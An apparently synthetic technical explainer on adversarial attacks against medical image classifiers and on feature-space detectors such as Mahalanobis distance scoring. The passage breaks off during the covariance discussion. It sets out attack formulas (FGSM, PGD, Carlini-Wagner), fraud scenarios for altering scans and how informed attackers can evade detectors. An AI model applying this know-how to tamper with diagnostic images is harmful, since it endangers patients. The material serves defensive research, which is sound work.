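# Detecting adversarial inputs to medical image classifiers from their internal representations

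## Adversarial images and the job of a detector

A diagnostic image classifier takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a retinal photograph, and returns a probability for each possible diagnosis. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly, using a change computed to make a classifier get it wrong. The change can be too small for a radiologist to notice, yet can make the classifier switch its answer from "healthy" to "diseased" with near-total confidence.

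A detector is a second program that runs alongside the classifier. It scores how unusual each incoming image is and holds back any image whose score passes a threshold, so that a person can look at it. It does not repair the image or correct the diagnosis. It may also hold back clean images, meaning images that nobody has tampered with, because a rare disease or an old scanner can make them unusual too.

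### From a scan to a diagnosis

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. In an ordinary 8-bit image, each number is a brightness level from 0 (black) to 255 (the maximum), and a colour image has three numbers per pixel. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

A neural network passes these numbers through a chain of layers, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as

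F = softmax ∘ Fₙ ∘ … ∘ F₁

with the image entering at the right. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match known diagnoses. The numbers that an internal layer produces for one image are that image's feature vector at that layer. The final layer gives one number per diagnosis, called a logit, and the softmax step turns the logits z into probabilities:

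pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2 for "diseased" and 0 for "healthy", for instance, become 88% and 12%.

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) used a network typical of the field. They took ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network already trained on everyday photographs, and replaced its top with a layer of 128 units followed by the classification step. The network reduces an image from 150,528 numbers to 128, and then to one logit for each diagnosis. The 128-unit layer is the last hidden layer, and it produces the feature vector used for classification. Detectors often take their input from this layer, although some also use earlier layers.

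The choice makes sense because the diagnosis depends on the image only through those 128 numbers, so an attack that changes the diagnosis has to change them. But the new numbers may not be unusual. An altered image of a healthy retina could produce a feature vector in the middle of those produced by clean images of diseased retinas, and a detector using only that layer could not tell it apart from them. This kind of detection therefore works only if adversarial images tend to produce feature vectors that clean images rarely produce, which has to be tested empirically.

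### How an attacker computes the change

Attacks use the same methods as training. During training, a loss function ℓ is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct diagnosis, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The same algorithm can compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. These values, one for each pixel, make up the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.

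Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(h(x), y))

Here x is the clean image, y its correct diagnosis, h the classifier and x′ the adversarial image. For each pixel value, the attacker uses only the sign of the gradient, which indicates whether brightening or darkening would raise the loss, and moves the value by ε in that direction. The perturbation size ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, so ε = 1/255 means one grey level. The attack requires a single gradient calculation, and Carlini and Wagner stress that it was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest possible change.

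Stronger attacks spend more computation. An iterative attack, such as BIM (basic iterative method) or PGD (projected gradient descent), takes many small FGSM-like steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, and PGD also starts from a random point and pulls back any pixel that strays more than ε from its original value. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, treats the classifier as linear around the current image, takes the shortest step that would flip the answer under that assumption, and repeats until the answer really flips. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a change η that makes

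‖η‖² + c · g(x + η)

as small as possible, where g measures how far the logit of the correct diagnosis still exceeds its best rival and c sets the balance between a small change and a wrong answer.

DeepFool's extra work produces smaller changes. On large photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that its changes were on average less than a tenth the size of those FGSM needed, measured by the overall length of the change rather than the largest change to any one pixel.

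### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why a change as small as one grey level can matter. Suppose the classifier computes a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and labels the image "diseased" if the total is positive. Let each weight be either 0.001 or −0.001, and let ε be 1/255, or about 0.0039.

FGSM raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative ones. Each pixel then contributes 0.001 × 0.0039, about four millionths, and every contribution has the same sign. The total shift is

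150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

An image that scored −0.30, on the healthy side, now scores +0.29.

If each pixel instead changes by the same amount but with a random sign, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of pixels: √150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.0015. The FGSM shift is √150,528, or about 388, times larger. To match a one-grey-level FGSM attack, random noise would have to change each pixel by about 388 grey levels, which is more than the full range from black to white.

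Goodfellow and colleagues found the same gap between the effects of random noise and computed changes in a real network that classified handwritten digits. At an ε of about 64 grey levels, which leaves the digits readable, the network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training on images with random noise of that size only reduced this to 86.2%, while training on FGSM images, now called adversarial training, reduced it to 17.9%.

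The linear explanation is incomplete. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the explanation depends on an image and its FGSM version lying on the same linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the networks it tested were markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The sum above still shows why coordinated changes affect the output more than noise does, but it is a poor guide to how far a particular network's output will move, which has to be measured by running the attack.

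### What the attacks do to medical classifiers

Ma and colleagues ran four attacks on classifiers for three conditions: diabetic retinopathy (diabetic damage to the retina) in retinal photographs, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on its test images at ε = 1/255.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
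|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.03% | 93.99% | 87.62% |
| FGSM | 1.15% | 1.90% | 29.98% |
| BIM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.21% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.43% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.21% |

With two possible diagnoses, guessing would be right about half the time, so accuracy near zero means that the attacker controls the output almost completely. The skin classifier was the most resistant to FGSM, but not to the iterative attacks. Its test set had only 533 images, so 0.21% is about one image.

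Accuracy under attack was lower when the classifier had more diagnoses to distinguish. On chest X-rays, FGSM with a perturbation size of 0.3/255 reduced accuracy to 16.26% with two classes, 10.07% with three and 3.01% with four.

The network took pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, where one grey level is 2/255. Ma and colleagues do not say which scale their ε refers to, so their 1/255 may be half a grey level. Saving the altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round away any change smaller than half a grey level. The smallest attacks in the paper therefore require an attacker who can alter the pixel values after the software has loaded the image.

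The chest X-ray classifier was also weaker than you would expect from its 93.99% accuracy. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, was only 61.25% on clean images. Accuracy can be high despite a low AUC when most of the test images belong to one class.

Ma and colleagues conclude that medical classifiers are much easier to attack than classifiers of everyday photographs, which they say often require an ε above 8/255. They attribute this mainly to the use of very large networks for simple two-way decisions, which makes the loss rise steeply around each image. The comparison somewhat overstates the robustness of photograph classifiers, because the 8/255 figure is for attacks that force one particular wrong label, which is harder with a thousand labels than with two. Carlini and Wagner made a well-known photograph classifier err by changing only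 the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one grey level. The finding that medical classifiers fail under tiny perturbations is well supported, but the size of the gap between them and photograph classifiers is less certain.

All of these were white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access and usually trains a substitute model on similar data, attacks that, and hopes the adversarial images also fool the target. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) tried both kinds of attack on the same three tasks, using PGD with an ε of 0.02 (about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1). White-box attacks reduced accuracy to 0% on all three. Attacks made on a substitute model reduced it to 0.01% on retinal images, 15.1%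 on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin images.

The substitute in that experiment had the same architecture as its target, which helps the attacker. This is plausible in medicine, since Finlayson and colleagues point out that nearly all of the most successful published systems adapted one of a few standard networks. An attacker may not even need a substitute, because the classifier is usually part of a commercial product that can be bought and taken apart, as Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) note in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*. An informed attacker, who takes into account the detector as well as the classifier, is harder to defend against than any attacker in these experiments.

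The weakness persists in newer work. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues attacked a network that grades CT image quality in place of human viewers in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (June 2026). The network scores, from 0 to 3, how confidently a person would see a faint cylinder inside a plastic test object. FGSM changed up to about 75% of the scores with alterations invisible to the eye, and the Carlini–Wagner attack changed about 52%.

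Adversarial training cut the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate to about 7% without measurably reducing the network's ordinary performance. After the training, FGSM still succeeded about 60% of the time at an ε of around 0.1, which Balli and colleagues class as imperceptible. The study involved no patients or diagnoses, and it gives ε on a normalised scale without stating the range, so its percentages cannot be compared directly with those of Ma and colleagues.

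### Who would tamper with a scan, and where

Finlayson and colleagues develop the financial motive most fully. They cite an estimate that medical fraud in the United States cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and they expect insurers to start asking for an algorithm's confirmation before they pay. A dermatologist who earns a fee per operation could then alter skin photographs so that the insurer's classifier always approves surgery. The company behind a drug trial could slightly alter scans so that tumours measure smaller. An insurer could alter mildly positive retinal images so that they are classified as negative, to avoid paying for operations.

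Finlayson and colleagues explain why someone committing fraud might use gradients to make an adversarial image rather than submit another patient's scan. Retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search for the same body under several names. Such a check would catch a swapped image but not an adversarial change to the patient's own image. The fraudster could also keep to borderline cases, where specialists disagree anyway and a second opinion proves little.

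Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) list other motives in *CT-GAN*, including insurance fraud, sabotaging a rival's research, and ransom, where a criminal alters a few scans and demands payment for revealing which ones. Levy and colleagues add that a patient might make an injury look slightly worse to jump the queue.

These motives do not all call for the same kind of tampering. Mirsky and colleagues used a neural network to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists who were unaware of the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and judged 94% of those with removed tumours healthy. An adversarial image, by contrast, looks unchanged to a person and misleads only the software. It suits an attacker who profits when the software's output is used on its own, as in automatic reimbursement, a computer-read trial result or a triage list. It is much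 less useful to the attacker if a doctor reads every scan independently.

Access is simplest for the dermatologist in the example, who takes the photographs and can alter them before sending them. An outsider has to reach the images somewhere between the scanner and the reader. Hospitals keep scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a network that links scanners, a central archive and radiologists' workstations. Mirsky and colleagues identify points in this network where an intruder could alter all scans or only some. With one hospital's permission, they tested this on a working CT scanner, using a medical dummy as the patient, and intercepted scans. A recent review, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, warns that cloud services and automated data exchange may expose patient data more widely.

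None of these works reports an adversarial attack on real patients. Finlayson and colleagues label their clinical examples hypothetical, and the breaches that Levy and colleagues list involved stolen or exposed records, not altered images. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a successful adversarial image looks normal and few institutions would have had the means to notice one.

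Simpler kinds of medical fraud, such as faking reports, are common and don't require a neural network. Insurance Post's *Zurich and HF expose fraud involving 2,600 fake medical reports* (2026) describes one scheme that the insurer Zurich helped uncover. For now, there are no known victims of adversarial attacks on medical image classifiers, so the case for detectors rests on the classifiers' demonstrated weakness and a plausible motive for exploiting it.

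### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

A detector's output is an anomaly score, a number saying how far an image's feature vector lies from those of clean images, and the user has to pick a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. Suppose a hospital tries a detector on 200 adversarial images and 1,000 clean ones, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
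|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Clean images | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags, 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Neither figure means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so the result should be reported as a detection rate of 90% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

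When researchers want one number that does not depend on the threshold, they usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random adversarial image gets a higher anomaly score than a random clean one. If three clean images score 1, 2 and 4, and two adversarial images score 3 and 5, the adversarial image has the higher score in five of the six adversarial-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%. The AUROC is the same measure as the AUC of the chest X-ray classifier above, with "adversarial" and "clean" in place of "diseased" and "healthy".

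A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless. If a detector scores 90% of adversarial images above every clean image and the other 10% below them all, its AUROC is 90%, and it catches 90% of attacks without any false alarms. If another detector scores every adversarial image above 90% of the clean images but below the remaining 10%, its AUROC is also 90%, but it catches nothing until the hospital accepts false alarms on 10% of its clean images. By the same reasoning, a detector with an AUROC of 98%, which the best detectors of Ma and colleagues exceeded, could still miss every attack at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

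## Why attacked medical images look unusual inside the network

Attacks on medical images leave a strong trace in the feature vectors. In *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, Yao, He and colleagues (2023) ran the same iterative attack, BIM, on a chest X-ray classifier and on a classifier of small everyday photographs (CIFAR-10). All five detectors they tested had an AUROC of 100% on the X-rays, with an ε of one grey level. On the photographs, the same detectors' AUROCs ranged from 76.4% to 99.8%, although ε was eight grey levels.

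This section covers why attacks disturb feature vectors and why the effect is larger for medical images than for others.

### How a small change grows

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured the disturbance at each layer l as

Eₗ = ‖fₗ(x′) − fₗ(x)‖ / ‖fₗ(x)‖

where fₗ(x) is the feature vector of the clean image at that layer and fₗ(x′) that of the altered one. They averaged this over 30 photographs attacked with an ε of 16 grey levels, and did the same for photographs with random noise. By the top layer, the attacks had disturbed the features far more than the noise had.

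A second network was trained to clean up attacked images before classification. It cut the average pixel difference between the attacked images and their clean originals from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy on the cleaned images fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining perturbation grew as it passed through the layers, and at the top it was nearly as large as it was without cleaning.

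*DAFAR* (2021) measured the distance between the late feature vectors of altered and original images of handwritten digits. Over 1,000 test images, the average distance was 36 for random noise, 103 for FGSM and 96 for PGD, all with a nominal size of about 76 grey levels. The attacks therefore moved the features about three times as far as noise did, a much smaller ratio than the 388 in the linear example with 150,528 pixel values. The ratio is smaller because these distances count movement in every direction, and noise causes a lot of movement overall, while the linear example counted only movement along the one direction that decides the diagnosis.

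Recent measurements suggest that the disturbance from an attack grows unevenly through the network, although its growth is often described as gradual, for instance in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), which illustrates it with pictures of feature maps. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), Yun, Masukawa and colleagues measured how much the disturbance grew from each layer to the next in twelve combinations of network and photograph dataset. They used harmless changes to the images to set a normal limit for each step. Attacks exceeded the limit at one or more steps in 87.5% of cases, compared with 3.6% for harmless changes. On average, the largest growth factor made up 70% of the sum of the growth factors across all steps. A detector that reads only one layer may therefore pick up much more or much less of an attack depending on the layer.

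*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that adversarial images produce new feature vectors, unlike those of other classes, that set off new patterns in the late layers. It traces the weakness mainly to the early layers. Adversarial training made a network much more robust when applied only to the early layers, but not when applied only to the late ones.

There is less evidence for growth in medical images. Li and Zhu (2020) make the same argument for chest X-rays in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, but they support it with the feature maps of one X-ray and its adversarial version.

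### Steps that all push the same way

Yao and colleagues offer a derivation of where the features go. Take a classifier with two classes, 0 for healthy and 1 for diseased. The last hidden layer produces features z₁, z₂ and so on, and each logit is a weighted sum of them (the constants make no difference here):

l₀ = Σᵢ wᵢ₀ zᵢ  and  l₁ = Σᵢ wᵢ₁ zᵢ

An attacker who wants a healthy image to come out as diseased tries to lower the loss J = −log p₁. With softmax probabilities, the derivative of this loss is p₀ with respect to l₀ and p₁ − 1 with respect to l₁. Each feature acts on the loss through both logits, so

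∂J/∂zᵢ = p₀ wᵢ₀ + (p₁ − 1) wᵢ₁ = (1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

because p₀ = 1 − p₁. The first factor is always positive. The second contains only weights, which stopped changing when training ended. The sign of the gradient on each feature therefore never changes during the attack. The attacker moves against the gradient, so a feature that counts more towards "diseased" always gets pushed up, and one that counts more towards "healthy" always gets pushed down.

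In an example with two features and invented weights, feature A has weight 1 for healthy and 3 for diseased, and feature B has weight 2 for healthy and 1 for diseased. The gradient is then (1 − p₁) × (−2, +1). Suppose each step of the attack raises A by 0.4 and lowers B by 0.2. Also suppose that among clean images of diseased patients, A ranges from 2 to 3.5 and B from 1 to 3.

| Step | A | B | p₁ | Gradient on A | Gradient on B |
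|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 12% | −1.76 | +0.88 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 73% | −0.54 | +0.27 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 95% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 99.97% | −0.0007 | +0.0003 |

The diagnosis has flipped by step 3. By step 10, A is at 5.0, well above anything a clean image produces. The gradient has shrunk more than two-thousandfold, but this doesn't slow the attack. FGSM, BIM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and multiplying a gradient by a small positive number doesn't change its sign. The attack therefore keeps taking full-size steps until it runs out of steps or reaches ε. Ma and colleagues ran BIM for 40 steps in their experiments.

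At step 5, though, the image is within the range of clean diseased images on both features, so a detector would have no basis for flagging it. Yao and colleagues present the derivation as showing that attacked features become outliers, but it proves only that the push on the features never reverses. Whether the features end up outside the range of clean images depends on how far the attack can move them within ε. The attacker can directly change only the pixels, and the earlier layers determine how closely the features follow the push.

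Yao and colleagues checked at least the direction of the feature changes that attacks cause, using a retinal classifier. They compared these changes with the weight differences and found that features with a larger weight difference in favour of the attacker's class increased more. The changes also pointed in similar directions across different attacks and across the iterations of BIM.

With more than two classes the argument gets weaker. If the attacker wants class t, the gradient becomes

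∂J/∂zᵢ = Σₖ pₖ (wᵢₖ − wᵢₜ), summed over every class k except t

and the probabilities pₖ shift as the attack goes on. Say a feature has weights of 1, 3 and 2 for three classes, and the attacker wants the third. The gradient is then p₁ₛₜ × (1 − 2) + p₂ₙ𝒹 × (3 − 2), or simply the second class's probability minus the first's. If those probabilities start at 10% and 80%, the gradient is −0.7 and the attack raises the feature. If they later stand at 30% and 10%, the gradient is +0.2 and the attack lowers it again.

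The attack is guaranteed to push a feature up only if the feature's weight for the attacker's class is larger than its weight for any other class. By the same reasoning, the attack always pushes a feature down if its weight for the attacker's class is the smallest. With ten classes and weights in no particular order, each group would hold about a tenth of the features. Yao and colleagues checked the multi-class result on CIFAR-10, but only on features from the first group, so their plot doesn't show how the other features change.

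Many medical classifiers don't have this problem. Li and Zhu's chest X-ray network covers 14 findings, but it treats each as a separate yes-or-no question, so the direction is again fixed for each one.

The direction depends on whose weights the attacker used. Li and Zhu found iterative attacks easier to detect than FGSM when the attacker had the real classifier, and harder when the attacker had only a substitute. Their explanation is that the disturbance from many small steps accumulates in the network that supplies the gradients, but much of it is lost in a network with different weights. This explanation fits the derivation well.

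### What might be special about medical images

The derivation isn't specific to medical images, so it cannot explain why attacks on X-rays are easier to detect than attacks on photographs. Ma and colleagues propose that the two kinds of image produce different features. In their visualizations of a late layer, a photograph activates a large part of the feature map, while a medical image activates a small and simple region. A distortion is therefore easier to notice in the features of a medical image than among the more complex features of a photograph.

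They also used Grad-CAM, a method that marks the parts of an image that contribute most to the network's answer. When they attacked a photograph of a cat, the marked area moved from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. When they attacked the medical images, it moved off the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

All of this evidence comes from a handful of example images. Ma and colleagues did not count how often attention leaves the lesion, or test whether those are the images that detectors catch. An attack could also move attention away from the lesion and still produce an ordinary-looking feature vector.

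Some measurements support the idea that medical images are simple. *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning* (2022) estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the images in a collection vary, and found it generally lower for radiology than for photographs. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) found that the intrinsic dimension of the feature vectors in the last hidden layer is usually lower than that of the images. If clean feature vectors vary in fewer ways, an attack has more ways to move a vector away from them. But neither paper tested detection, and the 2022 paper suggests that radiological features are harder to learn, which complicates the idea that the images are simple.

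Konz and Mazurowski also ran the best-controlled comparison of how vulnerable models trained on radiology and everyday images are to attack. They trained the same six networks on seven collections of radiology images and four of everyday images, using two classes, images of 224 × 224 pixels and equal numbers of training images throughout. The radiology models were still typically more vulnerable to FGSM, which is evidence against attributing the whole difference to oversized networks or to the number of classes.

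Their own candidate is "label sharpness", which measures how alike two images can be and still have different labels:

K = max |yⱼ − yₖ| / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖

taken over pairs of images x with labels y of 0 or 1. It was about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for radiology and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for everyday images. A small tumour changes the label of a breast scan and very little else, whereas a cat and a lorry differ all over. A network that has to separate near-identical images must react strongly to small differences. Across the six networks, the correlation between label sharpness and the damage done by FGSM was 0.47 to 0.77 at one grey level, and 0.18 to 0.58 at eight. Konz and Mazurowski are careful to say that other differences between the collections could be responsible.

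Li and Zhu suggest that attacked X-rays look unusual because clean ones are taken in a standard way. Radiographers follow set rules for positioning and exposure, whereas lighting and position vary in ordinary photographs. Clean X-rays should therefore produce feature vectors that lie close together, and an attacked X-ray should fall outside the group. This is plausible, but Li and Zhu did not measure how tightly the clean images cluster, or compare them with photographs or badly positioned X-rays. Results from Ma and colleagues suggest that standardisation isn't essential. Their retinal photographs were taken under a variety of imaging conditions, and one of the detectors still had an AUROC of 100% against all four attacks.

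### What the plots can show

Li and Zhu, Ma and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues illustrate their argument with t-SNE, a method that plots long feature vectors as points in two dimensions and tries to keep near neighbours together. In each case, the attacked images form a group separate from the clean ones. The plots are striking but easy to overinterpret.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that data with strongly separated groups and data with hardly any separation can produce the same t-SNE plot, because adding a constant to every squared distance between points leaves the result unchanged. It also proves that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in the paper's experiments distant outliers often ended up inside an ordinary cluster. The t-SNE plot from Yao and colleagues therefore can't establish their claim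 that the attacked features lie in "extreme outlier positions", and it may even understate the distance.

The detection results are better evidence, because they come from the feature vectors themselves and from images that the detectors had not seen. However, Ma and colleagues fitted their detectors to both clean and attacked images, so a high AUROC shows that the two groups differ, but not that the attacked group is the unusual one. Li and Zhu provide stronger evidence of that, because they could detect attacks with a model fitted to clean images alone.

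### How far the features can move

The most direct measurement is a stress test by Yao and colleagues. They changed BIM's objective from altering the diagnosis to raising or lowering the average feature value in a chosen layer as far as possible, with an ε of one grey level. They ran this on a ResNet-50 for retinal images, chest X-rays, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The features moved further for the two medical datasets than for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

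The table shows the average feature value for two of these collections before and after the attack raised it. The numbers come from an earlier version of the work, *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2020).

| Layer | Retina | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.048 → 0.084 (1.8 times) | 0.037 → 0.043 (1.2 times) |
| 45 | 0.191 → 0.731 (3.8 times) | 0.166 → 0.203 (1.2 times) |
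| 48 | 0.375 → 2.048 (5.5 times) | 0.190 → 0.264 (1.4 times) |

The effect on the retinal features also grows with depth, which provides some of the missing evidence for medical images. When it pushed in the opposite direction, the attack lowered the average at layer 48 by 74% for retinal images and 22% for CIFAR-10.

Part of the gap may be due to image size. The retinal images had 256 × 256 pixels and CIFAR-10 photographs have 32 × 32, so the attacker had 64 times as many pixel values to adjust, and small coordinated changes add up. Yao and colleagues also found that halving the resolution of three-dimensional brain scans along each axis made the classifier clearly harder to attack. The comparison with ImageNet is therefore more informative, because its photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10's, but they report it only as a graph. The evidence that medical features move more easily is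 reasonably good, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Easily moved features make ordinary attacks easy to notice, but they do not make detection secure. If a change of one grey level can multiply a feature's average value by five, a similar change may also be able to give that feature a value typical of clean images. Ordinary attacks overshoot because their loss is designed only to produce a confident wrong answer. The fixed direction also results from that loss, and an informed attacker can choose a different one, as Yao and colleagues did to evade the same detectors.

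## Scoring distance from clean images

A clean-only detector, such as Li and Zhu's, is fitted to clean images alone. It needs no examples of attacks, so its designer does not have to guess which attack will come. It does need a measure of how far a feature vector lies from those of clean images. This is usually the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean and adjusts for the spread of the features and the correlations between them.

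### From clean images to a score

The designer starts with a trained classifier and a set of clean images, normally the ones that trained it.

1. Freeze the classifier, so that its weights no longer change, and run the clean images through it.
2. At the chosen layer, reduce each image to one feature vector. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, which are small grids showing where in the image a pattern occurs. The average of each map supplies one number.
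3. Compute the mean of these vectors and their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.
4. For a new image, compute the feature vector in the same way and measure its Mahalanobis distance from the mean. Hold the image back if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, write the average in step 2 as

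fₘ = (1/D²) Σᵢ Σⱼ hₘ(i, j)

where hₘ is the m-th feature map, with D × D values. DenseNet-121, the network that Li and Zhu used, ends in 1,024 maps of 7 × 7 values when the input has 224 × 224 pixels, so averaging turns 50,176 numbers into 1,024. It also throws away position. A disturbance confined to one cell of a map moves the average by only 1/49 of its size.

For clean feature vectors f₁ to fₙ, step 3 computes

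μ = (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ

S = (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − μ)(fᵢ − μ)ᵀ

and step 4 gives a new feature vector f the anomaly score

D²(f) = (f − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ)

With a single feature, D² is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. When there are several features, the inverse matrix S⁻¹ also accounts for correlations between them. This is called the single-Gaussian score because it models all clean images with one Gaussian distribution.

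Suppose there are two features, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. One new image deviates from the mean by (1, 1) and another by (1, −1). Both lie at the same ordinary, or Euclidean, distance from the mean, √2. For a deviation (a, b), the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

which is 0.4/0.36 = 1.11 for the first image and 3.6/0.36 = 10 for the second. If clean feature vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, 95% of them have a D² below 5.99, so a cut-off there flags only the second image. Neither of its features is unusual alone, since each is one standard deviation from its mean. The combination is what clean images rarely produce.

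The cut-off grows with the number of features. For 1,024 Gaussian features, D² averages 1,024 on clean images and the 95% cut-off is about 1,100. Real features are not exactly Gaussian, so designers usually set the cut-off from the scores of clean images instead.

### A separate mean for each diagnosis

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the version that most later work builds on. It has a mean μ_c for each class c, and one covariance matrix that all classes share:

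S = (1/N) Σ_c Σᵢ (fᵢ − μ_c)(fᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ, where i runs over the images of class c

anomaly score = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The score is therefore the squared distance to the nearest class. Lee and colleagues negate the squared distance to each class and take the maximum, so in their paper a high score means an ordinary image.

The shared matrix is a weighted average of the classes' covariance matrices. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that this differs from the covariance of the whole dataset. For example, a feature might cluster around 0 in healthy patients and around 10 in diseased ones, with variance 1 in each group and equal numbers of both. The shared variance is 1, but the variance of the whole set is 26 because it includes the gap between the groups. An image with a value of 5 is five standard deviations from the mean of each group, so its class-wise score is 5² =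 25. The single-Gaussian score is based on distance from the overall mean, which is also 5, so the same image scores 0, the lowest possible.

One reason for sharing a matrix is practical. A class usually has too few images to support a matrix of its own, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. If each class is Gaussian and all classes have the same covariance, the probability of class c given the features is

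p(c | f) = exp(μ_cᵀ S⁻¹ f + b_c) / Σₖ exp(μₖᵀ S⁻¹ f + bₖ)

where b_c is a constant for each class. The squared terms in f are the same for every class and cancel. What remains is a softmax classifier with weights S⁻¹μ_c, so Lee and colleagues suggest that the features of a trained softmax classifier might follow such distributions. The argument runs in one direction only, since features with other distributions can also feed a softmax classifier. They do add some evidence: assigning each photograph to its nearest class mean was about as accurate as the original softmax classifier.

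They then improve the score in two ways. The first is input pre-processing, which changes the image slightly before scoring it:

x̂ = x − δ · sign(∇ₓ D²(x))

Here D² is the distance to the nearest class mean and δ is a small step. This is FGSM with the aim reversed, since it makes the image look more ordinary. According to Anthony and Kamnitsas, the distance typically changes faster for ordinary images than for anomalous ones, so the step widens the gap between them. The second improvement computes a score M_ℓ at each of several layers and adds them up with weights α_ℓ:

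M = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ

Lee and colleagues tested pre-processing and layer weights on a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, with pictures of house numbers as the anomalies. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the plain score flagged 54.5% of the house numbers. Pre-processing alone raised this to 92.3%, layer weights alone to 91.5%, and the two together to 96.4%.

Logistic regression sets the layer weights, and it needs examples of both ordinary and anomalous images. To detect attacks, Lee and colleagues fitted the weights to a tenth of the test images and their attacked versions. The means and the covariance still come from clean images, but the fitted weights make this an attack-trained detector, and its performance can depend heavily on the attack used for fitting. On a ResNet classifier of house numbers, the AUROC against DeepFool was 95.7% with weights fitted to DeepFool and 72.2% with weights fitted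 to FGSM. Against BIM, fitting the weights to FGSM instead of BIM lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 97.2% to 95.4%.

*Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Uwimana and Senanayake, 2021) applied the same method, including its layer weights, to blood-cell images. High AUROCs from this version are weak evidence of how well a clean-only detector would perform. Adding the layer scores with equal weights keeps the detector clean-only if the designer also chooses δ without using attacked images.

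### Estimating the covariance

A covariance matrix for d features has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 524,800 for 1,024 features and would be about 1.26 billion for the 50,176 numbers before averaging.

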